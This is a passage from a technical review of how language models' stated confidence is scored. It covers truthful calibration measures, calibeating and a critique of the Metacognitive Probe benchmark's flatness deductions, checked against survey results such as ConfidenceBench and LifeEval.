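ATB differs from ordinary calibration error most importantly in how it weights bins. A squared version of ECE divides each bin's squared total by the bin's size, so chance errors count for more in small bins. In the 100-question example, the variance of the number of right answers is 4.5 for the easy questions and 12.5 for the hard ones. Squared ECE gives the honest model (4.5 + 12.5)/(50 × 100) = 0.0034 and the constant model 17/(100 × 100) = 0.0017. ATB doesn't divide by bin size. The variances of independent outcomes add up to 17 whether the answers are in one bin or two, so chance contributes 0.0017 for both models, and regrouping the answers can't reduce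 that contribution.

The rest is real miscalibration. Always stating 0.73 gives an expected ATB of 0.0026, and the overconfident model that states 0.99 and 0.80 gets about 0.037.

On these 100 questions, the honest model and the constant 0.7 get the same ATB score, so ATB no longer penalizes informative variation but doesn't reward it either. They tie only if the constant matches the average chance of a correct answer on that exact set of questions. Hartline and colleagues also consider a forecaster that has to choose its method before the questions are drawn at random. If the questions come from a large pool that is half easy and half hard, some tests will have more hard questions than others. The honest model's average confidence changes with the mix, while the constant stays at 0.7. The honest model still gets 0.0017, but the constant's score rises to 0.0021, and honesty is the only best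 strategy in this setting. The whole argument assumes independent outcomes, so it may not hold for a test with several questions about the same passage, where one misreading could cause several mistakes.

### Exact truthfulness fails when outcomes arrive one by one

The approximate result from 2024 left open whether a better measure could make honesty exactly optimal in the sequential setting too. Gokul and colleagues prove that no complete and sound measure can, even when the events are independent.

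They illustrate the idea with a sequence of fair coin flips followed by an equal number of certain successes. With ten of each, all the flips fail in one of every 1,024 runs on average. In that run, an honest forecaster states 50% for the ten failures and 100% for the ten successes, so its record looks miscalibrated. A forecaster that states 50% throughout has ten successes in twenty forecasts, which looks perfectly calibrated. If the sequence is long enough, a complete and sound measure that ignores the order of events must give the second record a lower error. A forecaster can therefore lower its average error by lying about the certain successes when every flip fails and being honest otherwise. The full proof also covers measures that take order into account. It changes a calibrated record one entry at a time until the record is miscalibrated, and shows that at some step a lie lowers the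 forecaster's error.

This result has limited practical importance because the guaranteed gain shrinks exponentially with the length of the sequence, as the forecaster has to wait for a very rare run of luck. Gokul and colleagues also construct a complete and sound measure under which an honest forecaster's expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by only a tiny proportion on long sequences. They take an existing calibration error, subtract an allowance for chance, and add a small amount of the Brier score. ECE has no such guarantee, and in the rain example the strategic forecaster gains on almost every run.

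### When the forecaster also chooses the answer

A language model chooses the answer that its confidence is about, which was already a problem for the Brier skill score. Lu and colleagues show that truthful measures such as ATB have a problem here too, because they are not truthful when applied to a model's confidence in its own answer.

The counterexample uses questions with four options. On every question, option A has a 50% chance of being right, B and C have 25% each, and D has none. An honest model answers A with 50% confidence, and on 100 questions its expected ATB is 0.25/100 = 0.0025. Another model deliberately gives a worse answer, B, with 25% confidence. That confidence is also accurate, but the model's results are more predictable, so it gets a better expected ATB of 0.1875/100, or about 0.0019.

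The correction divides the share of wrong answers by the number of questions and adds the result to the score. That adds 0.005 for the honest model and 0.0075 for the other, for totals of 0.0075 and about 0.0094, so the honest model now scores better. Lu and colleagues prove that with this term, the best strategy is always to choose the likeliest answer and state its true probability. With n questions, the term is at most 1/n, so it barely changes the score on a long test.

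In the image experiments, the corrected measure followed accuracy more closely than ECE did, but it still depended on the number of bins. For the classifier with 40 training runs, the corrected measure's rank correlation with the error rate fell from nearly 1 with 2,000 bins to 0.69 with 20 and 0.27 with 5. The correlation stayed at 0.88 or above for a measure that checks the probability of every category, not only the chosen one. Using that measure on a language model would require a probability for each option, which a single stated confidence doesn't provide.

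### Calibration without any knowledge

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) raises a different doubt about calibration scores by showing that a forecaster can become calibrated without any knowledge of meteorology. The paper describes forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster's method involves no randomness, Nature can win by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points. But if the forecaster draws its numbers partly at random, and Nature has to choose the weather before seeing the draw, the forecaster can guarantee that its forecasts become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. It needs only a record of its past forecasts and what happened.

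*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that a single forecasting strategy can be calibrated against any weather. If a forecaster knew the strategy, possibly a random one, that decides the weather, they could announce the probability of rain each day and be calibrated. So every weather strategy has a reply that works. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that, in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who may randomise does as well committing first as replying. The forecaster can therefore commit to one strategy that works without knowing the weather strategy. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an expected error of at most 0.1.

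*Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that calibration alone can't distinguish expertise from procedures that use no information. A language model that always states its past accuracy as its confidence is a simpler case, although its calibration depends on future questions being about as hard as past ones.

Foster and Hart reply that the Brier score is a better test of expertise because it also rewards resolution. The Foster and Vohra method can produce a calibrated score while ignoring whatever the forecaster knows. *Calibeating* gives a procedure for gaining calibration without losing expertise. The procedure replaces each number the forecaster states with the success rate on the earlier occasions when the forecaster stated that number. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by the full calibration error. Correcting forecasts in hindsight does the same, but this procedure uses only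 past results, and its guarantee holds even if an opponent picks the outcomes.

After enough graded answers, the procedure would correct the overconfident model's 0.99 and 0.80 to roughly 0.9 and 0.5, but it would leave the constant 0.7 roughly unchanged. It requires earlier answers to be graded as right or wrong, which is realistic for tasks such as code with automatic tests but not for many everyday questions.

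Some of these guarantees don't carry over to other scores. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that a forecaster who becomes calibrated by the usual squared measure also becomes calibrated under every bounded proper score. But they also construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters where one does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under the spherical score, another proper rule. So the ranking of two informative forecasters can depend on the rule, although Bröcker's result implies that their ranking against the best constant forecast cannot.

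### What the theorems assume about the forecaster

The truthfulness results concern a forecaster who knows the true chances and picks its numbers to get the best expected score. Haghtalab and colleagues study truthfulness only for forecasters with this knowledge, and Gokul and colleagues make the same assumption. No theorem here shows that a language model knows the true chances or tries to get the best expected score. A model that always states 95% may do so because of its training data or the wording of the prompt, not because of ECE. Lu and colleagues caution that their guarantees about ranking models require nearly calibrated confidence, which language models often lack after the later stages of training.

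Even without those two assumptions, replacing any model's stated confidences with their average can't raise its ECE, whether or not the original numbers were honest. A developer who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the lowest ECE may therefore end up with flatter confidence, even though no model was exploiting the score. The constant's advantage is only about 0.012 in the 100-question example and about 0.001 on 10,000 questions. That is too small to hide overconfidence of 20 or 30 points, but on a short test it can change which of two nearly calibrated models ranks higher.

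## A benchmark that deducts points for flat confidence

Under the Brier score, the only penalty for flat confidence is that the model gets no credit for resolution. In the example with success rates of 90% and 50%, that credit would be 0.04, or 4 points on a scale of 100. The penalty is much larger in Oliveira's Metacognitive Probe, a set of five tasks published in May 2026. One of the tasks deducts 30 points out of 100 from a model that states the same confidence on every question.

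### The task and its formula

The task has 12 short questions about facts such as the year of the Battle of Lepanto, the atomic number of tungsten and the number of strings on a viola. The model returns each answer with a confidence from 0 to 100 in JSON, a text format that a script can read. The script marks an answer right only if it matches the expected wording, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. Eight models took the test in April 2026 on Kaggle, a Google platform for data science competitions and benchmarks. None is among the newest models now.

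The score turns the Brier score round so that higher is better, then subtracts two deductions:

score = 100 × (1 − Brier score) − 20 × max(0, 1 − s/S) − 10 × max(0, 1 − r/R)

Here s is the standard deviation of the 12 stated confidences, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average, and r is the gap between the highest and the lowest. A model loses no points if s reaches the threshold S and r reaches the threshold R. If all 12 numbers are the same, s and r are zero and the model loses the full 30 points, regardless of which number it stated or how many answers it got right. The score can't go below zero.

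Oliveira kept the thresholds out of the main results to make the rule harder to exploit, but readers can infer them. For the next round of testing, the paper lists 8, 10 and 12 as possible values of S and 48, 50 and 52 as possible values of R. The middle values, 10 and 50, reproduce the published score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the calculations below use them.

### Two groups of models

Oliveira describes two strategies, varying confidence and keeping it nearly constant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 varied theirs, with standard deviations of 15.1 and 11.2, and scored 88 and 79. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Next each had a standard deviation of zero, and Flash had 1.4. These four models each lost 26 to 30 points.

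Flash came last with 41. It gave a confidence of 100 for all four answers that the script marked wrong, and its only lower confidence, 95, was for a right answer. Sonnet's confidence averaged about 92 on right answers and 79 on wrong ones.

The confidence of two other models, GLM-5 and Gemma 3 27B, varied enough to avoid the standard-deviation deduction, and they scored 71 and 57. Gemma finished below Pro, which got 62 even after losing 30 points. Gemma's stated confidence was far from the outcomes, with a Brier score of about 0.4, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

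On the benchmark's other confidence task, which had 24 questions, Flash scored 88, the best result of the eight. Its confidence and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.80), so it tended to state higher confidence when it was right. Pro and Qwen also had correlations of about 0.5. GLM-5 and Gemma, which had varied their confidence on the 12 facts, had correlations of only 0.12 and 0.26, neither clearly different from zero. The margins are wide and the task's grading rubric was ambiguous, as Oliveira acknowledges. Still, the results give little support to the idea that flat confidence is a fixed trait of a model.

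Oliveira's main finding is the 47-point gap between Flash's two scores. Oliveira tentatively suggests that training on human feedback teaches a model to adjust its confidence within one context, but that this skill doesn't carry over to others. However, Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, scoring 12 points higher on the 12 facts than on the other task, and Oliveira presents the idea only as a reason for further experiments.

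### Checking the numbers

The calculations in this part apply the published formula to the published data and don't appear in Oliveira's paper. If a model always states a confidence of 100, its Brier score is the share of answers it got wrong, so its final score is its accuracy in percent minus 30. That gives 61.7 for 11 of 12 correct answers and 53.3 for 10. After rounding, these match the published scores of Pro and DeepSeek-R1 (62 each) and of Qwen (53).

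Adding the deductions back changes the ranking:

| Model | Standard deviation | Published score | Before deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.1 | 88 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.2 | 79 | 79 |
| GLM-5 | above threshold | 71 | 71 to 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 62 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 62 | 92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | above threshold | 57 | 57 to 63 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 0 | 53 | 83 |
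| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 | 41 | 67 |

GLM-5 and Gemma have a range of scores because they may have lost up to six points for varying their confidence too little. Without deductions, Pro and DeepSeek-R1 would have come first, ahead of Sonnet. Each stated one confidence number throughout, but that number was close to its accuracy on an easy test, which the Brier score rewards. The size of the deduction therefore decided which model won, since Pro would have stayed in front if the maximum had been below about four points.

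The paper gives Flash's score before deductions as 60, which is inconsistent with the other figures it publishes for Flash. Four wrong answers at 100 and one right answer at 95 give a Brier score of (4 + 0.05²)/12, or 0.334, which is 66.6 points before deductions. With thresholds of 10 and 50, Flash loses 17.1 points for its standard deviation and 9.0 for its range. That leaves 40.5, which rounds to the published 41. Oliveira uses the 60 to argue that Flash was 28 points behind Sonnet before any deduction, but the gap should be about 21.

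Oliveira recalculated the scores with nine combinations of low, middle and high thresholds to see how much the choice of thresholds matters. Flash's score ranges from 32 to 58 in the table. The deductions can't exceed 30 points, so Flash's score can't fall below 36.6, yet two of the nine entries are 36 and 32. Sonnet's entries don't fit the formula either. The formula subtracts the two deductions separately, so raising the standard-deviation threshold from middle to high should change the score by the same amount whatever the range threshold is. But Sonnet stays at 88 if the range threshold is low and drops from 88 to 86 if it is in the middle, and rounding can't explain the difference. The table is therefore weak evidence that the results hold under other thresholds.

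The paper reports another contradictory result for DeepSeek-R1. It lists 8 of 12 answers right, a standard deviation of zero and a score of 62, which can't all be true. With eight right answers, the best constant confidence is 67%, which gives 77.8 points before the deduction and 47.8 after it. Eleven right answers would explain the 62, though the standard deviation could be wrong instead. Oliveira cites DeepSeek-R1 as a model with the same accuracy as Flash and a much better score, to show that accuracy alone didn't cause Flash's low score. If DeepSeek-R1 had 11 right, that comparison fails, and the differences among the four flat models come almost entirely from how many questions they answered correctly.

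Two of the four Flash answers marked wrong were correct. Flash named the physicist Robert B. Laughlin where the key had "Robert Laughlin", and Lord Ismay where the key had "Hastings Ismay", the same man. Marking both as right raises Flash from 41 to 57 and cuts the gap between its two tasks from 47 points to 31. A third answer, that the Hawaiian alphabet has 12 letters, is debatable because the count is 13 if the ʻokina, the sign for a glottal stop, is considered a letter. Other models may have lost points in the same way, so the corrected ranking is unknown.

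Automatic grading has caused similar trouble elsewhere. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, rechecked a set of free-text answers that a script had graded by matching strings. Of the 168 answers the script had marked wrong, 83 differed from the correct answer only in notation, such as a formula written with a subscript. In a study of confidence, this kind of mistake means that a correct answer given with a confidence of 100 is counted as a confident error.

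### What the deductions reward

The deductions depend only on the stated numbers. Suppose a model states 100 on eleven questions and 50 on one question chosen at random. The standard deviation is 14.4 and the range is 50, so the benchmark deducts nothing. Compared with stating 100 on that question, stating 50 lowers the score by (0.5)²/12, or 2.1 points, if the answer is right and raises it by 6.25 points if the answer is wrong. Either way, the model avoids the 30-point deduction for stating 100 throughout.

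If Pro had 11 right answers and had given a confidence of 50 on one of them, it would have scored 89.6 and come first, ahead of Sonnet. The 50 wouldn't have helped a reader work out which answer was wrong.

The earlier example of easy and hard questions shows how much the rule pays for information and how much for variation alone. Take six questions with a 90% chance of success and six with a 50% chance. The expected scores are:

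| Stated confidence | Before deductions | Deductions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70 | 79.0 | 30.0 | 49.0 |
| Always 100 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| 90 on easy, 50 on hard | 83.0 | 2.0 | 81.0 |
| 90 on six and 50 on six, at random | 75.0 | 2.0 | 73.0 |
| 99 on easy, 80 on hard | 78.1 | 6.4 | 71.7 |
| 100 on eleven, 50 on one at random | 70.4 | 0 | 70.4 |

A model that always states a confidence of 70 can gain 24 points by assigning 90 and 50 at random. Learning which questions should get 90 adds only 8 more points. Random assignment also scores higher than the overconfident model that states 99 and 80, although that model separates easy questions from hard ones. The honest model loses 2 points because its confidence has a range of 40, below the threshold of 50.

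The rule isn't proper, because a model can raise its expected score by misreporting its confidence. Suppose a model has a 70% chance on all 12 questions, so an honest report would be 70 for each. If it raises half its numbers to 71 and lowers the other half to 69, it loses 0.01 points in expected Brier score and recovers about 2.5 points of the deductions. The Brier loss is tiny because it grows with the square of the change, while the deductions shrink in direct proportion as the spread grows. A small misreport therefore raises the expected score whenever an honest report would be flat enough to lose points. Moving a single number 50 points from the true chance lowers the Brier score by 2.1 points on average, whatever that chance is.

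Some deductions leave honest reporting of confidence as the best strategy. Taggart and Loveday (2026) note in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* that adding a term that depends only on the outcome doesn't change which forecast gets the best expected score. A fixed deduction for each wrong answer is one such term. Once the model has chosen its answer, the deduction is the same whatever confidence it states, so the deduction creates no incentive to misreport.

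Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, studies a similar added penalty for classifiers that give a probability to every category. Under the usual Brier score, a forecast that puts the wrong category first can beat one that puts the right category first. In one example, giving 51% to the wrong category and 49% to the right one gets a penalty of 0.520, while a correctly classified forecast gets 0.653. (This version sums the squared errors for all categories, so it can reach 2.) Ahmadian shows that a large enough added penalty for putting the wrong category first prevents this. With three categories, anything above one sixth is enough. The score stays strictly proper as long as ties follow a fixed order, because an honest forecaster already puts the most likely category first, which minimizes the expected added penalty. By contrast, honest reporting doesn't always minimize the flatness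 deductions.

Human forecasting competitions have run into similar problems. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) examines a participation-weighted Brier score that could reward misreporting. In one scenario, moving a forecast from 60% to 75% improved the score by 12%. The company Good Judgment had pointed out the problem during a forecasting programme run by a US intelligence research agency, but the other participants voted not to fix it. According to the paper, such flaws are likely to matter most when somebody optimizes heavily for the score. For language models, that could be a developer who trains on the benchmark or tests hundreds of prompts against it. Nothing in Oliveira's results suggests that any of the eight models tried to exploit the deductions.

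A model could also avoid deductions by accident. If the script couldn't read a confidence, it entered 50 by default, so one unreadable reply from a model that otherwise always stated 100 would have removed nearly all of its deductions. The script didn't need the default for any of the 96 answers, but Cacioli found that in another dataset, a script had entered 50 by default for 980 of one model's 1,500 answers.

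### The case for the deductions

Oliveira's main argument is that if a model always states the same confidence, a company can't use that number to decide which answers to check, even if the model's average confidence is accurate. Oliveira argues that a benchmark meant to inform deployment should count this as a failure. Suppose a company has a person check every answer with a stated confidence below 80. On this task, that person would have checked some of Sonnet's errors but none of Flash's, because Flash stated 100 on all of its errors.

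The Brier score gives too little credit for separating easy questions from hard ones. It ranks the overconfident model that does this slightly below a model that always states 70. The problem is worse on an easy test, where a model that gets 11 of 12 right and always states 100 has a Brier score of 0.083, which leaves little room for a more informative model to do better. A benchmark designer who wants to reward discrimination has good reason to add something to the Brier score.

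But standard deviation is a poor measure of how well a confidence cutoff can pick out answers for a person to check. Six answers at 100 and six at 80 have a standard deviation of 10.4, enough to avoid that deduction, but none would fall below a cutoff of 80. The model with one random 50 would have a person check that answer, but it would be no more likely to be wrong than any other.

Oliveira also argues that the deductions only amplify an existing difference, since Flash trailed Sonnet without them. This is true of Flash with the corrected gap of 21 points, though the gap shrinks to about 4 points if the two mismatched names count as right and Sonnet's score stays the same. It isn't true of Pro or DeepSeek-R1, which were ahead of Sonnet before the deductions.

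### Is the same threshold fair to every model?

Oliveira questions whether the benchmark's own rule is fair. Four of the eight models lost points under the standard-deviation threshold, which could reflect differences in how developers build and train models. The benchmark could instead rank each model's spread against the others' or set different thresholds for different designs, but Oliveira leaves both options for later work. He defends a common threshold on the grounds that a company applying the same confidence cutoff to every model would care about absolute numbers. Oliveira asks readers to treat the score as performance under one uniform rule, not as a fair comparison of designs.

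That is a reasonable answer to the objection about designs. But neither alternative would solve the larger problem, because both would still reward random spread. A common threshold can also penalize a model that is always right. A model that answers all 12 questions correctly with a stated confidence of 100 each time scores 70, one point below GLM-5, and could score higher only by stating less confidence in a correct answer. The same penalty applies to a model that states constant confidence because it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

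Accurate models are especially likely to lose points for flat confidence. As a model improves on a fixed set of easy questions, its honest confidence moves towards 100 on all of them. Its confidence then varies less, and the benchmark deducts more points unless it adds harder questions. If a model answered every question correctly, the fair conclusion would be that the test can't measure its discrimination, because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

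### Other ways to deal with constant confidence

The simplest alternative is to leave the Brier score unchanged, as *ConfidenceBench* does, and measure variation separately. Wang and colleagues report how many different confidence values a model uses across a test. This count identifies a model that always states 100, and it doesn't affect the model's calibration score. Random numbers also produce a high count, just as they produce a high standard deviation, but a model gains no points for it.

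Sonnet would have beaten Pro on the Brier skill score without any deduction. Sonnet's published averages fit 10 right answers out of 12, which gives it a skill score of about 0.1. A model that always states 100 has a skill score of 1 − 1/a, where a is its accuracy. This is −0.09 for Pro, which had 11 right answers, and about −0.5 for Flash. Random variation would lower the score further. However, the skill score is undefined for a model that gets everything right.

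Weather forecasters have studied a more principled way to stop constants from competing with informed forecasts. A score is equitable if every constant forecast gets the same expected score. Jolliffe and Stephenson's argument that a proper score can't do this assumes that the score changes smoothly with the forecast. Taggart and Loveday drop that assumption and construct a rule with both properties. For a language model with 70% accuracy, it would work like this:

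- a wrong answer costs 0.7 if the stated confidence was above 70%, and nothing otherwise;
- a right answer costs 0.3 if the stated confidence was 70% or lower, and nothing otherwise.

A model that always states 100 is wrong 30% of the time and loses 0.7 each time, for an average penalty of 0.21. A model that always states 50 is right 70% of the time and loses 0.3 each time, which also averages 0.21. Stating 90 or 50 at random gives the same average. A calibrated model, which states 90 on easy questions and 50 on hard ones, loses only 0.11 on average. This rule therefore rewards variation only when it is informative, as the flatness deductions were meant to do.

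The drawback is that the rule only uses whether the stated confidence is above 70. Stating 71 gets the same score as stating 100, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The overconfident model that states 99 and 80 also gets 0.21, because both numbers are above 70, even though it ranks the questions correctly. A benchmark would need another score to check the stated numbers. It would also have to set the 70% in advance, and a model can change its accuracy by choosing different answers.

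Cacioli instead screens for unusable confidence before calculating any score. The idea comes from clinical personality tests, where psychologists check whether somebody has answered "true" to everything before they interpret the results. The screen divides answers into high and low confidence, then measures how often a model's wrong answers had high confidence and how often its right answers had low confidence. This separates a model that is confident about everything from one that doubts everything. Neither model's confidence is useful, but the remedies may differ.

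Like the flatness deductions, an early version of the screen looked for fixed patterns without checking whether variation in confidence was informative. In simulations, a model that had high confidence in a random 80% of its answers passed about half the time. Cacioli then added a requirement that confidence be measurably lower on wrong answers, which cut the pass rate to 2 or 3%. A model that fails the screen loses no points. The screen has a separate verdict for tests with too little data.

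### Twelve questions and eight models

Twelve questions would be too few for that screen, which needs at least ten errors before it estimates how often a model is confident in its mistakes. To establish that a model is confident in nearly all of its mistakes, the screen needs 35 errors if the model was highly confident in every one, and 139 if it was highly confident in 95%. Flash made four errors on Oliveira's task, two of them mismatched names. The published scores suggest that Pro made only one. With a single error, any measure of discrimination depends entirely on the model's confidence in that one answer.

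Repeating the test added little evidence, because the retests used the same questions and some models gave identical output every time. The retests show that the scoring is stable, but not that the same models would have flat confidence on another set of facts. An earlier draft reported a 61-point gap between the two confidence tasks for Pro, which shrank to 23 points when Oliveira revised the tasks.

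Oliveira also chose the thresholds after seeing the eight models' results, and warns against reusing them. Choosing them afterward probably had little effect on which models lost points for low standard deviation, because the four flat models were all at 1.4 or below. Flash would score between 40 and 41 with any of the thresholds listed for the next round. The maximum deductions of 20 and 10 matter much more, because they determine whether Sonnet or Pro comes first.

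Cacioli's study is close to an independent check on Oliveira's because it includes all eight of the same models. After each of 452 two-option questions, a model had to keep or withdraw its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew only three answers, all of them wrong, and Flash withdrew four, three of them wrong. Both models' low confidence was very rare but informative, which a measure of spread alone could easily miss. DeepSeek-R1, which Oliveira lists as stating one fixed confidence on every fact, withdrew 95% of its right answers in Cacioli's study.

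In the same study, Cacioli asked models for numerical confidence on up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.77 and Qwen 3 Next 0.75, although both gave flat confidence on Oliveira's task. Gemma 3 27B, which avoided the standard-deviation deduction, had only 0.57. The questions were different, so these results don't contradict Oliveira's measurements, but they suggest that the deductions are a poor guide to how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones on other questions. Cacioli chose several of the screening rules after seeing the data, but these AUROC figures don't depend on them.

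*Prajna-Bench* (2026), another Kaggle benchmark, partly supports the contrast between Claude and Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 27% of the 100 questions and Flash on 26%, while Sonnet 4.6 never did. When Pro gave 100, it was right only 58% of the time. So the Gemini models overused the top of the scale, but their confidence was far from constant.

Oliveira planned a larger study for the third quarter of 2026, with at least 20 models and 100 human participants. It would compare each model's stated confidence with its agreement across eight repeated answers, which could help distinguish constant confidence that is honest from constant confidence that ignores available information. Oliveira also planned to choose the thresholds at random from the listed values and keep them secret until scoring ends. A model could still exploit the rule by stating 100 on eleven questions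 and 48 on one, which gives a standard deviation of 15 and a range of 52, enough to meet every threshold on the list. If the answer marked 48 is right, the model loses 2.3 points.

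## How much confidence varies in surveys of current models

Oliveira's twelve questions were too few to show how much a model's confidence usually varies. Larger surveys test several models on hundreds or thousands of questions. Many report each model's accuracy alongside its calibration scores, so readers can calculate what the model would have scored if it had stated the same confidence for every answer.

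### ConfidenceBench and each model's own baseline

*ConfidenceBench* has 200 questions, 50 of each of four types: puzzles about moving objects, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and unknowable facts such as the colour of the kiosk in Madrid. ffrench-Constant and colleagues keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Fifteen models each answered the whole set three times. A volunteer answered it once, with internet access and one minute per question.

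Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score among the models, 0.103, and the volunteer scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than the random guesser's 0.1875.

That is an odd standard for these models, since all of them were right more than half the time. It's better to compare each model with its own flat baseline, a(1 − a). The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracies and aren't in the paper.

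| Answerer | Accuracy | Brier score | Flat baseline | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
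| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini was right more often, so a constant confidence would have given it a score of 0.143, and its actual confidence improved on that by 0.040. Opus improved on its own constant score by 0.079, and the volunteer improved on theirs by 0.103. When all sixteen are ranked by skill score, the volunteer comes first and Gemini 3.1 Pro drops to eighth.

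The comparison also changes which models look bad. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models that did worse than 0.1875, but it did better than its own constant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly matched theirs, and only Flash-Lite did much worse than its own.

Flash-Lite's confidence varied widely, with nearly all its numbers either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, but its accuracy hardly depended on the number it stated. If it had stated 90% every time, its Brier score would have been 0.2472 + (0.90 − 0.553)², or 0.368, almost exactly its actual score. It would probably have lost no points to Oliveira's flatness deductions. Opus 4.6 used the whole scale, and its answers were right more often when its stated confidence was higher.

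The volunteer's accuracies on the four types of question were 88%, 92%, 56% and 28%, which average 66%, but the paper's main table gives 70.5%. With 66%, the flat baseline would be 0.224 and the volunteer's lead would grow. But this was one person who could look things up, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. GPT-5 Nano may look better than it should because it refused 18.7% of the questions. If the averages include those refusals, the scoring rule assigned it an accurate confidence of 25% on each one, which it never stated.

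*ConfidenceBench* also rewards varying confidence unusually heavily, because it mixes easy arithmetic with questions that nobody could answer without having been there. Somebody with the volunteer's accuracies could have scored 0.157 just by recognising each question's type and stating their accuracy for that type. The volunteer's 0.105 is well below that, so the volunteer's confidence must also have separated right from wrong answers within at least some of the types.

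### LifeEval and visible differences in difficulty

Surveys usually have to infer how hard a question was from how many models got it wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a test called LifeEval, for which US life tables give the actual probability that any guess is right. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Even without the tables, it is clear that a guess is much more likely to be within 20 years than within one.

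The eleven models lowered their confidence on the harder versions, but not by enough. With a margin of one year, they stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. From the narrower margin to the wider one, the true probability rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

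Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. It can occur without a general tendency toward overconfidence. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

Models vary widely around the average. Michael and colleagues measured how fast each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence fell as fast as difficulty rose, and a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changed. The five models sold as reasoning models averaged 0.17, with DeepSeek-R1 lowest at 0.05. The six chat models averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, an old and small model, had a slope of 0.996. Its stated confidence averaged 79.8%, while its guesses had a 53.0% chance of being right. Its ECE was 0.267, close to the 0.268 that the formula |c − a| gives for constant confidence.

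Some reasoning models probably remembered the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found almost none in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose slope was still only 0.18, so memory can't explain the whole difference. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Most current models reason before answering, so the chat models' results may be a poor guide to them.

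The team also used five existing question sets. Llama 3.1 8B got 91% of a set of science questions right and stated 95% confidence on average. On logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, its accuracy fell to 34%, but its average confidence fell only to 89%. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident. It stated about 82% confidence on both sets but got 98% of the science questions and 97% of the LSAT questions right.

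A model's confidence can also be responsive on one task and flat on another. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence followed difficulty fairly well on LifeEval, with a slope of 0.33. In another task, it estimated how likely existing answers, presented as its own, were to be right. Its estimates averaged 95.7%, but only 52% of the answers were right. Even if it gave every right answer 100%, it must have averaged at least 91% on the wrong ones. Its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, averaged 60% on the same answers.

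Michael and colleagues registered their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. But they later changed LifeEval's scoring rule from counting hits to using the life-table probability. They also kept only the questions that every model answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 LSAT questions.

### When the spread is misleading

In a test on bird taxonomy, six OpenAI and Anthropic models estimated the sizes of genera, families and orders. GPT-4o had the best ECE because its confidence and accuracy were both nearly constant and happened to match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct confidence values than Claude Sonnet 5 but was worse calibrated. With 54 questions per model, the test was too small to rank the strongest models, but it shows that a model with nearly constant confidence can get the best ECE.

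Uninformative variation in confidence can also come from the survey itself. In Nel's test on Kalshi questions, Qwen3-235B's probabilities appeared to vary widely but barely track outcomes. The model gave 73 events an average probability of 4%, and 36% of them happened. It gave 39 events an average of 94%, and 46% of them happened.

The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes", so a number above 50 should go with the answer "yes". Based on the published counts, Qwen would have been right on 52% of the questions if it had always answered in line with its stated probability, but its reported accuracy was 65.7%. The same calculation gives 51% for Kimi-K2, against a reported 67.1%, and 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2, against 64.3%. So each model's answer must have conflicted with its stated probability on at least 14% of the questions.

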